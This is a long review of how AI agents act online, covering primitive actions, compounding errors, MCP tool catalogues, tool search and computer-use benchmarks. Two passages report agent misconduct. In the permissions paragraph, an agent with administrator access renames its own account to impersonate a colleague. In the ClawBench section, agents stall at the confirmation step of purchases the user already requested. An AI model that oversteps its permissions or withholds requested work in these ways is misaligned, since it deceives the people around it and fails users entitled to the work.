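Chen argued that agents would have to write code because nobody could list every online action. The size of the list alone doesn't support that conclusion. An agent can combine a small set of primitive actions, such as clicks, keystrokes or shell commands, into an unlimited number of longer ones, just as people can write new sentences with the 26 letters of English.

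With m primitive actions, there are mⁿ sequences of length n, and infinitely many sequences if n has no limit. An agent that can click and type can in principle use almost any website that people use, including new ones. An infinite action space therefore doesn't by itself prevent an agent from taking any particular action.

But an infinite set of actions can still leave some out. An agent whose only tool is `send_email` can send endless different emails and do nothing else online. The choice of primitives therefore determines which actions an agent can take. Clicks and keystrokes are good candidates because people do most things online with them. Code is another, and Nguyen and colleagues chose Python for their agent partly because it lets the agent build new actions out of earlier ones.

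Even with the right primitives, the agent has to find a sequence of them that works, carry it out reliably and have permission to do so.

Hausknecht and colleagues' game-playing agent, NAIL, shows that an agent with a broad action space can still perform poorly. It combined 561 common verbs with the objects it found in each game, using two sentence patterns that could express the vast majority of human players' commands. It won a 2018 competition on 20 games it had never seen, but it earned an average of only 2.56% of the available points, compared with 1.66% for an agent that chose actions at random.

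NAIL ranked its options with a simple language model trained on web page titles, which favoured sensible commands such as "open the door" over odd ones such as "open the torch". Later systems used stronger models to write the commands. According to *A Survey of Text Games for Reinforcement Learning informed by Natural Language*, a version of GPT-2 trained on text games was competitive with agents that received a list of valid commands from the game. A good language model can skip nearly all the useless sequences, so the agent doesn't have to search through 10³³ of them.

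Permission is a separate problem, because an agent may be able to do things that it shouldn't. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The task didn't authorize it to change user accounts, but the chat software let it, so this agent would have done better with a smaller action space.

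### How errors compound over many steps

Primitive actions also make tasks longer. Moving a lunch takes one call to `move_event`, but it might take 20 clicks and keystrokes on the calendar's website. If each step succeeds with probability p and any mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. At 95% per step, the single call succeeds 95% of the time, but the 20 steps succeed only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A typed tool can therefore be worth writing even for something the agent could already do with primitive actions.

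Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same model to ask how many steps an agent can take before its chance of success falls to s:

H = ln s / ln p

An agent with 95% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 14 steps. At the same chance of success, it can manage about 69 steps with 99% accuracy and 693 with 99.9%. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, makes the manageable task ten times as long.

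The formula assumes that steps are independent, that accuracy stays constant, and that the agent never recovers from a mistake. If an agent with 95% accuracy per step noticed and repaired four out of five of its mistakes, its effective accuracy would be 99%, and it would complete 20 steps 82% of the time instead of 36%.

One mistake can make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each. On every turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up histories that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. Accuracy also fell somewhat over time with an error-free history, probably because the conversation had become so long. Models from 2025 that reasoned before answering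 weren't affected by earlier errors.

The length of a task can affect even its first steps. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) ran four experiments on two open reasoning models. In every experiment, asking for twice as many steps lowered the model's average accuracy on the steps that the short and long versions shared. Much of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt. Squaring a model's accuracy on a 10-step task may therefore overestimate its accuracy on a 20-step task.

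Evidence from more realistic tasks is harder to interpret. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that agents fail at a roughly constant rate for each minute of that time. He withdrew the idea in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton convinced him that agents do better on very long tasks, and worse on very short ones, than a constant rate would predict.

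Zhao points out that METR's success curve can't show that the risk falls during any one task, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose agents have a 1% chance of failing at each step in half of all tasks and a 20% chance in the other half. On the first step, the average failure rate is 10.5%. After 20 steps, the agents have failed nearly all the hard tasks, and the average failure rate on the remaining tasks is about 1.3%. Agents seem to become more reliable as they go, although the rate hasn't changed in any task.

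*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It says runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

Wang and colleagues used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the median run, the original error came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents correct their mistakes and succeed.

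### How much work do public tools cover?

Coverage is the share of wanted actions for which a ready-made tool exists. Nobody has measured it for everything people do online, but the AI company Cohere has made the largest attempt to measure something like it for paid work. In May 2026 its researchers collected 696,291 tools on 123,069 MCP servers from seven public directories. They compared these with O*NET, a database of tasks in American occupations.

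The researchers matched each tool with the most similar task in O*NET and asked a language model whether the tool carried out that task. Tools failed if they only gave information to a person doing the task, or if they handled one step of a process that a person still coordinated. About 18,000 tools (2.6%) passed, and these matched 1,380 different tasks, about 15% of the tasks in O*NET that software could perform. Of the 923 occupations in the database, 419 had no tools.

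The 2.6% figure is a share of tools, not of work, and it is low partly because the test is strict. `send_email` would probably fail, because most tasks that involve sending an email also involve other steps. Cohere grouped the unmatched tools that describe some kind of work into 1,136 categories. In 693 of these, the tools did recognizable work, but in smaller pieces than O*NET lists.

The test also considers each tool alone, but an agent can combine several. An agent with one tool that reads invoices, another that looks up orders and a third that makes payments might be able to handle a company's bills from start to finish, even if all three tools failed the test. Browser tools might also fail it, although they can reach far more services.

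The 15% figure is closer to a measure of coverage, but it gives every task the same weight, so a task that thousands of people do each day counts no more than one that a few people do each year. If developers wrote tools for the most common tasks first, the share of work that tools cover could be well above 15%.

Cohere's data leave out the private servers that many companies write for their own databases and internal software and have no reason to publish. Cohere treats 2.6% as a minimum because it thinks these servers' tools are probably more often for back-office work, which O*NET describes. Including them could only raise the number of matched tasks above 1,380, but it would lower the percentage if fewer than 2.6% of the private tools passed the test. The language model may also have passed some tools that don't complete the whole task.

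The lack of tools for 419 occupations doesn't show that agents can't do the work. Some of these jobs are mostly physical, so an online tool would be of little use. In others, an agent might manage with a browser or its own code, without a tool made for that job. Cohere says that a missing tool means only that no developer has yet judged the task ready for one.

The tools developers build partly reflect what AI can do. Across 178 occupations, estimates of how much of the work language models could speed up correlated with tool coverage at 0.54, which explains about 29% of the variation. In a smaller comparison of 65 occupations, workers' wishes about what to automate were unrelated to what developers had built. Developers may also build for themselves first, and most of the tools that Cohere could match to an occupation were for computing, as in Stein's smaller census.

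Developers also repeat one another's work. The Zipf calculation assumed that each new tool would serve the most common task without one. In Cohere's data, there are about 13 matching tools for every task that has any, and more than a thousand tools match the single task of using software to generate new images. A real catalogue can therefore grow much faster than its coverage.

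## What happens when an agent has too many tools to choose from?

Each new tool gives an agent something else it could do, but it can also make the agent worse at using the tools it already has. The definitions take up space in the prompt, and the model has more chances to choose wrongly. ToolLLM, a 2023 project by Yujia Qin and colleagues, aimed to teach language models to use more than 16,000 real APIs. Putting all of them in one prompt was impractical, so the system first searched for the APIs closest to each request. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both offered developers a similar search.

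### The cost of tool definitions

Models read text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and providers charge by the token. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from November 2025, describes an example agent connected to five MCP servers (GitHub, Slack, Sentry, Grafana and Splunk). The definitions of their 58 tools use about 55,000 tokens before the user has asked for anything. Anthropic has seen tool definitions use 134,000 tokens in its own work.

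The number of tools is only a rough guide to how many tokens their definitions take up. Slack's 11 definitions average about 1,900 tokens each, while GitHub's 35 average about 740. Arcade, a company that runs tools for business agents, has 8,252 tools whose definitions average only about 210 tokens. Together, though, they total 1.76 million tokens, more than any model tested in *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (Partee, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) could read at once.

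The model also has to process the definitions again at every step. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexMCP*, gave agents more than 300 tools, with definitions of about 30,000 tokens. An average task took 12 calls to the model, so the definitions alone came to about 360,000 tokens. Providers charge much less for text they have recently processed, often about a tenth of the normal price. With that discount, the 12 copies cost as much as 2.1 copies at full price:

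1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1

The discount doesn't free space in the context, though, and the repeated text still slows each step. Some developers limited the number of tools. According to *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025), the coding agents Cursor and Cline allowed no more than 40 at once.

### Why models choose the wrong tool

Anthropic says the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and passing the wrong arguments, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. Judging by the names, a mix-up could send a private alert to a whole channel. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* reports that Claude starts choosing less accurately when it has 30 to 50 tools, but it doesn't describe the tests behind that figure.

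A model can also choose a broad tool when a narrower one is correct. In *TRACER*, Kher, DK and colleagues (2026) built a test with 128 customer-service tools for a shop and a telephone company. Five of the tools did specific jobs, such as splitting an order into two shipments. Another tool, `get_order_details`, was loosely relevant to requests for any of those jobs. On steps where one of these specific tools was correct, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose `get_order_details` 36% of the time. This fell to 16% when the researchers showed the model only five likely tools at a time.

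In *Looking Is Not Picking* (2026), models that chose the wrong tool seem to have located the right one first, rather than overlooking it. The paper measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its prompt as it produces an answer. In failed calls, the correct tool's definition received the most attention 80% of the time, compared with 21% by chance. Moving or repeating that definition in the prompt fixed at most 23% of the failures, while adjusting the model's internal calculations fixed 59% to 91%. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, however, and the 21% figure suggests that they typically had only about five tools to choose from, so the result may not apply to large models with long lists.

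Even one unnecessary tool can lower a model's performance. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) gave six models questions they could answer without a tool. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 99.8% of them when it had no tools, but only 65.6% when it had one it didn't need. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 8% of trials. Two other models, GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast, were almost unaffected.

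### What a schema leaves out

After choosing the right tool, the model still has to fill in its arguments, and the schema often doesn't show how they are used in practice. Anthropic gives the example of a tool that creates support tickets. Its schema defines the due date as a string, so "Nov 6, 2024" and "2024-11-06" are both valid, even if the ticket system accepts only one. The schema also doesn't specify when to include the reporter's contact details or how quickly staff should respond to a critical problem.

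Anthropic's remedy is to put sample calls in the tool's definition. One might show a critical fault with full contact details and a short deadline, and another a minor request with only a title. In Anthropic's tests, sample calls raised accuracy on complex arguments from 72% to 90%. They also make the definition longer, so Anthropic recommends them mainly for complicated tools. Some tools in *TheMCPCompany* (2025), a benchmark with more than 18,000 tools, call Microsoft's cloud service Azure and need up to 39 arguments.

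### Tool-space interference

Tools that work well separately can hinder one another when an agent has them all. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft named this "tool-space interference". It can make an agent take more steps, use more tokens, recover badly from errors or fail altogether.

One example is Magentic-One, a team of agents that could already use the code-hosting site GitHub through a browser or the command line. Adding GitHub's MCP server gives the team a third route, so it has to choose among three at every step. The routes also don't share state. If one agent switches to a different version of the code in the browser, the command line stays on the old version, and access through the MCP server doesn't log the browser in.

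To find out how common the conditions for interference were, the researchers started 1,470 MCP servers and had GPT-4.1 test their tools automatically. They found that:

- 775 tools had names that clashed with tools on other servers, and 32 servers had a tool called `search`.
- Most servers had four tools or fewer, but the largest had 256.
- Half of the tools they called successfully returned 98 tokens or fewer, but one returned an average of 557,766, which is more than GPT-5 can read at once.
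- Of 5,983 results without an error flag, GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 described an error. One search tool returned only "error: job".

Without the flag, a harness treats a failed call as a success, and the model has to notice the problem in the text. The survey probably overstates how often this happens to real users, since the researchers had no accounts for many of the services. They also counted conditions that could cause interference without measuring how many tasks failed because of it.

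Microsoft recommended a standard way to group tools by server, which would prevent name clashes. It also suggested that developers publish the expected length of each tool's output.

### How tool search works

Tool search keeps most tool definitions out of the model's context until the model searches for them. Suppose the agent that handles Ana's lunch has 400 tools. Anthropic's version works as follows.

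1. The developer marks most of the tools as deferred. The harness still sends Anthropic every definition, but the model at first sees only the search tool and any tools that aren't deferred. Anthropic recommends keeping the three to five most-used tools loaded, which here would include `send_email`.
2. The user asks the agent to move the lunch. The model has no calendar tool in its context, so it calls the search tool. In one version of the search, it writes a text pattern such as `.*calendar.*`. In the other, it writes an ordinary query such as "move a calendar event", and a standard formula called BM25 ranks the tools by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight.
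3. Anthropic's software searches the names, descriptions and arguments of all the tools and returns up to five matches, unless the model asks for more.
4. The software adds the full definitions of those tools to the conversation.
5. The model chooses `move_event` and calls it in the usual way. It can call the tool again later without another search.

If the first search fails, the model can try different words. *Synthesizing Procedural Memory* (Gaurav, Akarsh and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that searched for a way to fetch emails and found only tools for attachments, so it then searched for "list messages" and "get emails".

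Developers can also replace the word search with an embedding search. An embedding represents a text as a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An embedding search could match "reschedule my lunch" to `move_event`, even though they share no words. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 97.1% hit rate with three results per search, in a test with 121 tools from five MCP servers.

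In an example from Anthropic, tool search reduced the context used before any work began from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. OpenAI offers a similar feature for GPT-5.4 and later models. Its *Tool search* recommends putting tools in groups of fewer than ten, so that the model initially sees only each group's name and description. The coding agent Hermes also switches to search when the definitions of its MCP and plugin tools would take up more than 10% of the context, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents.

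Anthropic accepts at most 10,000 deferred tools per request, so Zapier's catalogue of 30,000 wouldn't fit. A gateway can avoid this limit by storing the tool definitions on its own server. Arcade's gateway gives the agent three tools: one finds suitable tools, one runs them, and one lists the available apps.

### Does tool search make agents more accurate?

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that tool search raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% on its internal tests with large tool libraries, and the newer Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. The gain was smaller for Opus 4.5, at 8.6 percentage points rather than 25, but the stronger model also had fewer errors to remove. Search was almost as effective for Opus 4.5 when measured by the share of errors it eliminated, which was 42%, compared with 49% for Opus 4.

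The table lists these figures alongside later results. The tests differ in their tasks and types of search, so only the two numbers within each row can be compared.

| Test | Model | Full list | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, internal | Claude Opus 4 | 49% | 74% |
| Anthropic, internal | Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.5% | 88.1% |
| Kher and colleagues, 128 tools | GPT-5.4 | 58.2% | 58.3% |
| Partee and colleagues, 100 tools | GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.5% | 84.4% |
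| Partee and colleagues, 100 tools | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 91.4% |
| Li and colleagues, 315 tools | Gemini 3 Flash | 55.3% | 36.9% |
| Li and colleagues, 315 tools | Claude Opus 4 | 41.8% | 25.5% |

Kher and colleagues found that when they corrected GPT-5.4 after every step, it chose the right tool 61.9% of the time from a short list of 5 and 57.2% of the time from all 128. The short list's advantage disappeared when the agent had to complete tasks without corrections, because one early mistake could lead to a situation where the search that produced the list had no useful records. For GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, search raised the task completion rate by up to 15 percentage points.

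The search method also matters. In the same study, a plain embedding search over a smaller set of 46 tools lowered the accuracy of xAI's Grok 4.20 from 62.4% to 35.8%, even though it returned ten tools per search. The study's own method, which also used records of earlier successful runs, raised accuracy to 70.8%.

For the strongest models, there is now better evidence that tool search lowers cost than that it raises accuracy. Partee and colleagues at Arcade tested the company's gateway on office tasks in services such as Gmail and Slack. Compared with a fixed list of 100 tools, the gateway reduced input tokens by 17% in Codex and 40% in Claude Code, with no significant change in the number of completed tasks. The total bill fell by 5.5% in Codex, which could be chance, and by 22% in Claude Code. But in the Claude Code runs, the gateway also kept very long tool results out of the conversation,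 so that saving can't be attributed to search alone.

Each search for a tool adds a step, so repeated searches can use more tokens than they save. Codex sessions with one search typically used 28% fewer input tokens than sessions with the fixed list, while those with three searches used 32% more. Partee and colleagues estimate that a fixed list is more efficient for fewer than about 25 to 28 tools.

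Anthropic's documentation lists tool search as available on models up to Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, but gives no accuracy figures for the newer models. All the table's results for 2026 models come from tests with 100 or 128 tools, so they don't show how well those models would perform with thousands.

### ComplexMCP and tools that depend on one another

Search lowered Opus 4's score in Li and colleagues' tests but raised it by 25 points in Anthropic's. The results probably differ because the tests used different kinds of tasks.

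The ComplexMCP benchmark has 315 tools on 15 MCP servers. Seven of the servers imitate apps that keep their state between calls, including a shop, a messaging service and a stock-trading service. Many of the tools work only after the agent has used others. To send a message, for example, the agent may first have to speed up the network connection, find the recipient's identifier, unblock the contact and obtain permission. A search for "send message" is unlikely to return a tool for network speed, but the full list at least includes it.

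The researchers also used a small, general-purpose embedding model for their searches, and a better one might have found more of the tools. But Zhang (2026) found the same weakness in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, which compared several kinds of search on 345 requests in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Each request needed at least two tools, and the median was six. The simpler methods, which needed no training on AppWorld and at most one call to a language model, found every necessary tool for fewer than 10% of the requests, even with 16 results. A method that let language models explore the catalogue found every necessary tool for 30%, but it typically took about 31 model calls and five minutes per request. It usually found the tool that the request named and missed the ones that supplied its inputs.

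Zhang then tested an agent on 60 tasks, giving it the results of the best search for each. It succeeded on all 21 tasks for which the search had found every necessary tool, but on only 2 of the other 39. Some of those 39 could have been harder, so Zhang ran them again with the correct tools. The agent then completed 26, which shows that the missing tools had caused most of the failures.

ComplexMCP has 47 tasks written by hand, and the hardest needs more than 30 different tools and 60 calls. A random seed, a number that fixes the benchmark's random choices, determines the starting data and when tools temporarily fail. This lets researchers repeat a test exactly or vary it. The scoring compares the final state of the apps with the correct one:

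completion rate = M / T

misbehaving rate = M_b / T

T is the number of things that should change, M is the number the agent changed correctly, and M_b is the number it changed but shouldn't have. An agent passes only if its completion rate is 1 and its misbehaving rate is 0. If it moves Ana's lunch correctly but deletes another meeting, it fails.

Gemini 3 Flash did best of the models, passing 55.3% of tasks with an average completion rate of 85.8%. GPT-5.1 passed 19.1%. Three human volunteers who used the same tools passed 93.6%.

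The researchers describe three main types of failure. The first comes from the size of the tool set. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024, did markedly worse when they had more than 300 tools to choose from, but Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 still performed well as the researchers added irrelevant tools.

Another common failure was to assume that an app started out empty. An agent might add items to a shopping cart and check out without noticing that the cart already contained a banana, and so buy the banana too. Agents also gave up after temporary errors that a retry would have fixed. GPT-5.1 did this especially often, and averaged only 2.6 successful calls per task, compared with 10.1 for the volunteers. A shorter list of tools wouldn't fix either problem. Chen's agent that couldn't open a tweet got stuck in much the same way.

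*Δτ-Bench* (2026) also suggests that finding tools is only part of the problem. With GPT-5.5, Codex found 90% of the relevant tools, but about four out of five tools it retrieved were irrelevant. Agents did better when the researchers removed the irrelevant ones. Once an agent had exactly the right tools, telling it the correct sequence of steps barely helped further. Its remaining mistakes came mostly from using the tools incorrectly or inefficiently.

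Li and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the best agents of late 2026. Newer models have done much better on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI with 220 tools on 36 real servers. Scale AI reported a top pass rate of 83.6% in June 2026, compared with 62.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 in an earlier report. Scale AI changed the scoring in April 2026, so some of the increase may come from that change. MCP-Atlas tasks are also shorter than Li and colleagues' tasks, at three to six calls each, and the agent sees only a limited selection of the tools.

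### What became of the 2023 suggestions?

One of Chen's 2023 suggestions for helping agents choose among their commands was to compare the embedding of the model's reply with embeddings of more detailed command descriptions. Developers now use embeddings similarly, but mainly to shorten the list before the model chooses, though Anthropic's two ready-made tool searches don't use them.

Chen also wanted a separate component to rank possible actions. He pointed to a method for ranking an agent's memories, which combined scores for recency, importance and relevance. The ranking formula of Kher and colleagues has a similar form:

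s = [(1 − w)L + wP] / T

P measures how often agents called a tool next after the same sequence of calls. L measures how closely the current conversation resembles earlier ones in which agents called that tool next. The system learns what values to give w and T at each step. The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and T scales the scores without changing their order. In the largest test, w averaged only 0.019, so the ranking depended almost entirely on L. The method needs records of successful runs, which don't exist for a new tool.

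With tool search, agents can change their set of actions partway through a task, as Chen proposed. The model searches for new tools as an ordinary part of its work, not only when it gets stuck. OpenAI also lets developers add tools at a chosen point in the conversation. They can remove tools the model has already loaded, but they then lose the discount on the repeated text that follows.

Like Chen, Anthropic recommends testing, but much of its advice is about how to design the tools. Its *Writing effective tools for agents* suggests replacing separate tools for listing users, listing events and creating events with a single `schedule_event` tool that finds a free time and books it. The model then has fewer tools to confuse and fewer steps to get wrong, but someone has to know in advance which steps belong together.

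Chen thought that training models on records of agents' work might also help. Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple did this in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), using simulated apps with 10,472 tools in total. Their agents started each task with only a few tools for listing apps, listing an app's tools and reading the documentation, so they learned to look for what they needed. When there was little training data, adding tasks for the same tools was useful, but as the amount of data grew, adding new tools became more valuable. The trained agents also did well on benchmarks whose tools they had never seen.

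When a search finds no tool because nobody has written one for a service, Anthropic's software returns an empty list, and the agent has to reach the service another way, such as through its website.

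## How well do agents act through websites and screens built for people?

Most online services have a website or an app, even if no one has written a tool for them. Agents can use these sites and apps through a few basic actions, such as clicking, typing, scrolling and opening web addresses. Developers write these actions once, and the owner of the service doesn't have to do anything.

Some agents act only inside a browser. In *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), a test on copies of common web apps, the basic actions are clicking an element, filling in a field, choosing from a menu, scrolling, opening an address and going back. Other agents control a whole desktop with a mouse pointer and keyboard, so they can also use a spreadsheet or a photo editor.

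### One step on a web page

Suppose the agent has moved the lunch with Ana and now has to change the table reservation. The restaurant has a website but no tool the agent can call.

1. The harness captures the page. It may take a screenshot, or it may read the accessibility tree, a text outline of the page that browsers produce for screen readers. One line of the outline might be `[48] button "13:00"`. Many agents get both, sometimes with the element numbers drawn on the screenshot.
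2. The model decides what to do next and which element to use. Matching an intention to a place on the screen is called grounding. With the outline, the model can write `click('48')`. With only a screenshot, it has to give the button's position in pixels, such as (412, 655).
3. The harness performs the click, and the website responds as it would to a person.
4. The harness waits for the page to change and captures it again.

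If the model clicked the wrong button, it may find out only from the new page.

Grounding was a major weakness of early agents, but *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that other mistakes had become more common. Language models and people reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. They confirmed 122 of the failures and looked for the earliest mistake that caused each one. In only 9 of these runs, the agent had chosen the wrong place on the screen. In 36 runs, the largest group, the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results". In another 20 runs the agent got stuck in a loop of plans, and in 18 it broke one of the task's requirements.

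The reviewers often disagreed about the type of mistake, so these counts are approximate. But the harness could catch many of the repeated clicks with little computation by comparing each page with the one before it, though it would have to allow for pages that are slow to load.

An agent can also choose the right action but carry it out too late. In a hotel-booking task from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark by XLANG Lab and collaborators, an advertisement moves around the screen. A person closes it without much thought. The agent finds the close button in its screenshot, but the advertisement has moved by the time the agent clicks.

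### Short desktop tasks

In 2024, XLANG Lab released OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in web and desktop programs. A script checks the state of the computer after each task. *OSWorld* reports that people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model 12%. In July 2025 the lab repaired faulty tasks and renamed the benchmark OSWorld-Verified.

The best models have since passed the human score. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the lab's official results, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026. Fable 5 used only screenshots and ordinary screen actions, and six other models that worked this way also beat the human score of 72.36%. A year earlier, the best such model, Claude Sonnet 4, had scored 43.9%. The highest score overall, 90.2%, came from Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a system that could also run code.

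The human figure comes from the original tasks, before the repairs, so the comparison isn't exact. Some of the remaining failures were probably also caused by errors in the benchmark. Of the 57 failed OSWorld runs that Dong and colleagues checked, 8 had completed the task in a way the script didn't recognize, and 2 had failed because of a broken task. One task required the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery. If the script wrongly rejected the same share of Fable 5's failures, the model's true score would be about 88%. Dong and colleagues didn't check any successes, so they can't tell how many runs passed by mistake.

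OSWorld-Verified is no longer hard for the best models. A typical task takes a person about two minutes, and few tasks involve more than one or two programs.

### Long desktop tasks

OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim by reading the company's guidelines, collecting receipts from email, comparing them with bank charges and finding an employee number in an old report. A new email may arrive partway through and change what the agent has to claim.

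Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, such as whether a field has the right amount. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the two scores that the benchmark reports. The full score is the percentage of tasks in which every checkpoint passes. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints that pass in each task, with more weight on some than others:

partial score for one task = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

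Here wᵢ is the weight of checkpoint i, and cᵢ is 1 if it passes and 0 if it doesn't. If an agent passes 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints but fails the last by attaching the wrong receipt, it earns a partial score of 96% and a full score of zero. Someone would still have to find the mistake before the company paid the claim.

In the launch paper, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, fully completing 20.6% of tasks and earning a partial score of 54.8%. If it had passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with a probability of 54.8%, it would have completed about one task in 11 million. It completed about one in five, so it must have done some tasks very well and others badly. The partial score alone doesn't show this, because an agent that completes half the tasks and fails the rest entirely has the same partial score as one that half-completes every task.

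Later models have improved on both scores. Steel.dev, which provides browsers for agents, collects the results in the table. A dash marks a full score that Steel.dev doesn't list.

| System | Partial score | Full score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% | Launch version, June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | Launch version, June 2026 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | August version |
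| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Run by Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | – | Offline part of the August version |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – | Offline part of the August version |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Run by Simular, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | August version, with modified tasks and grading |

The August version changed both tasks and grading, so part of the rise since June may come from those changes. Anthropic modified the tasks and grading further for Fable 5.1, so that model's 41.7% isn't directly comparable with the other full scores. The benchmark's own leaderboard can't show how the models currently rank, because as of early September it hadn't been updated since 25 June, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026).

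The choice of score can also change the ranking. Simular's agent has a higher partial score than Opus 5 but completed fewer tasks. The full score is usually the better guide for someone who wants to hand over a whole job.

The launch paper's analysis covers only models from early 2026. None of the models it compared by task length completed any task that takes a person more than about 2 hours 43 minutes. Even among tasks that take a person less than half an hour, agents averaged a partial score above 70% on only 11%. Many of the other short tasks needed quick reactions or a careful look at an image or video.

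Agents in *OSWorld 2.0* also lost track of instructions, missed messages that arrived while they were working, and guessed when they should have asked the user. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from or repairing mistakes. In one purchasing task, a chat message changed the rules while the agent was handling an earlier request, but the agent kept following the old rules.

### Everyday tasks on live websites

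Researchers can't reset a real shop after each run as they can a simulated website, so until recently most tests on live websites only had agents look things up. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests purchases, bookings and job applications on real websites without completing them. It has 153 tasks on 144 sites.

For each task, a person goes through the whole process while the software records it. The person then identifies the final request, the message from the browser that would place the order or submit the application. When an agent attempts the task, a browser extension and a monitoring program let earlier traffic through. If the agent triggers the final request, they save its contents and block it before it reaches the company. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compares the agent's run and saved request with the person's and decides whether the agent passed. An agent can pass by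 a different route if the result is equivalent.

The blocking worked in all 153 human runs. But the company never receives the request, so the test can't show whether the company would have accepted the order. The researchers also left out tasks that needed phone verification or government ID, and payments they couldn't safely block. People often meet these obstacles, so the scores may overestimate how many real errands an agent could finish.

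| Model | Tasks passed | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | $7.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | $1.02 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | $0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | $1.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | $1.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | $3.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | $1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | $0.11 |

There were 68 tasks that none of the eight models completed, and no task that all eight completed. Human reviewers agreed with the automatic verdict on 93% of Sonnet 4.6's runs and 85% of GPT-5.4's. Using the reviewers' verdicts instead would have raised the two models' scores only slightly, to 34.6% and 8.5%.

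Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% on OSWorld-Verified, 33.3% on ClawBench and 8.3% for full completion on OSWorld 2.0. The harnesses differed, but the range shows that one score is a poor measure of an agent's general ability to use screens. Newer models would probably do better on ClawBench, since they score much higher on the other two tests.

Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 64 tool calls when it succeeded and 120 when it failed, often because it kept retrying something that didn't work or ran into a site's defences against bots. GPT-5.4, by contrast, averaged only 13 calls per task and often stopped too early.

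For six of the eight models, many failures came at the last step. The agent filled in the forms and reached the confirmation page but never pressed the button, which Zhang and colleagues call hesitation. Some of it may be caution that developers trained into the models, and many users would want an agent to check with them before it spends their money. In these tasks, though, the user had already asked for the purchase or booking.

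### Web apps that researchers can reset

WebArena-Pro is more recent, but it tests agents on 20 simulated web apps instead of live sites. Its 300 tasks include writing a note that summarizes a support ticket and finding the fastest flight. The best agents were Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, which each completed 62.3% of the tasks. The researchers removed tasks that a test agent solved on its first attempt, so the score would be higher on an ordinary mix of tasks.

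Codex completed 67.2% of tasks that stayed within one app, but only 52.1% of those that needed two or more. In a task with two apps, an agent may have to find a fact in one and enter it correctly in the other, which creates more chances for error.

Results also depended on the harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 48.0% of the tasks in OpenCode, a coding agent, and 30.3% in a simpler browser agent. The two set-ups gave the model different ways to read audio and video, so the harness may not explain the whole gap.

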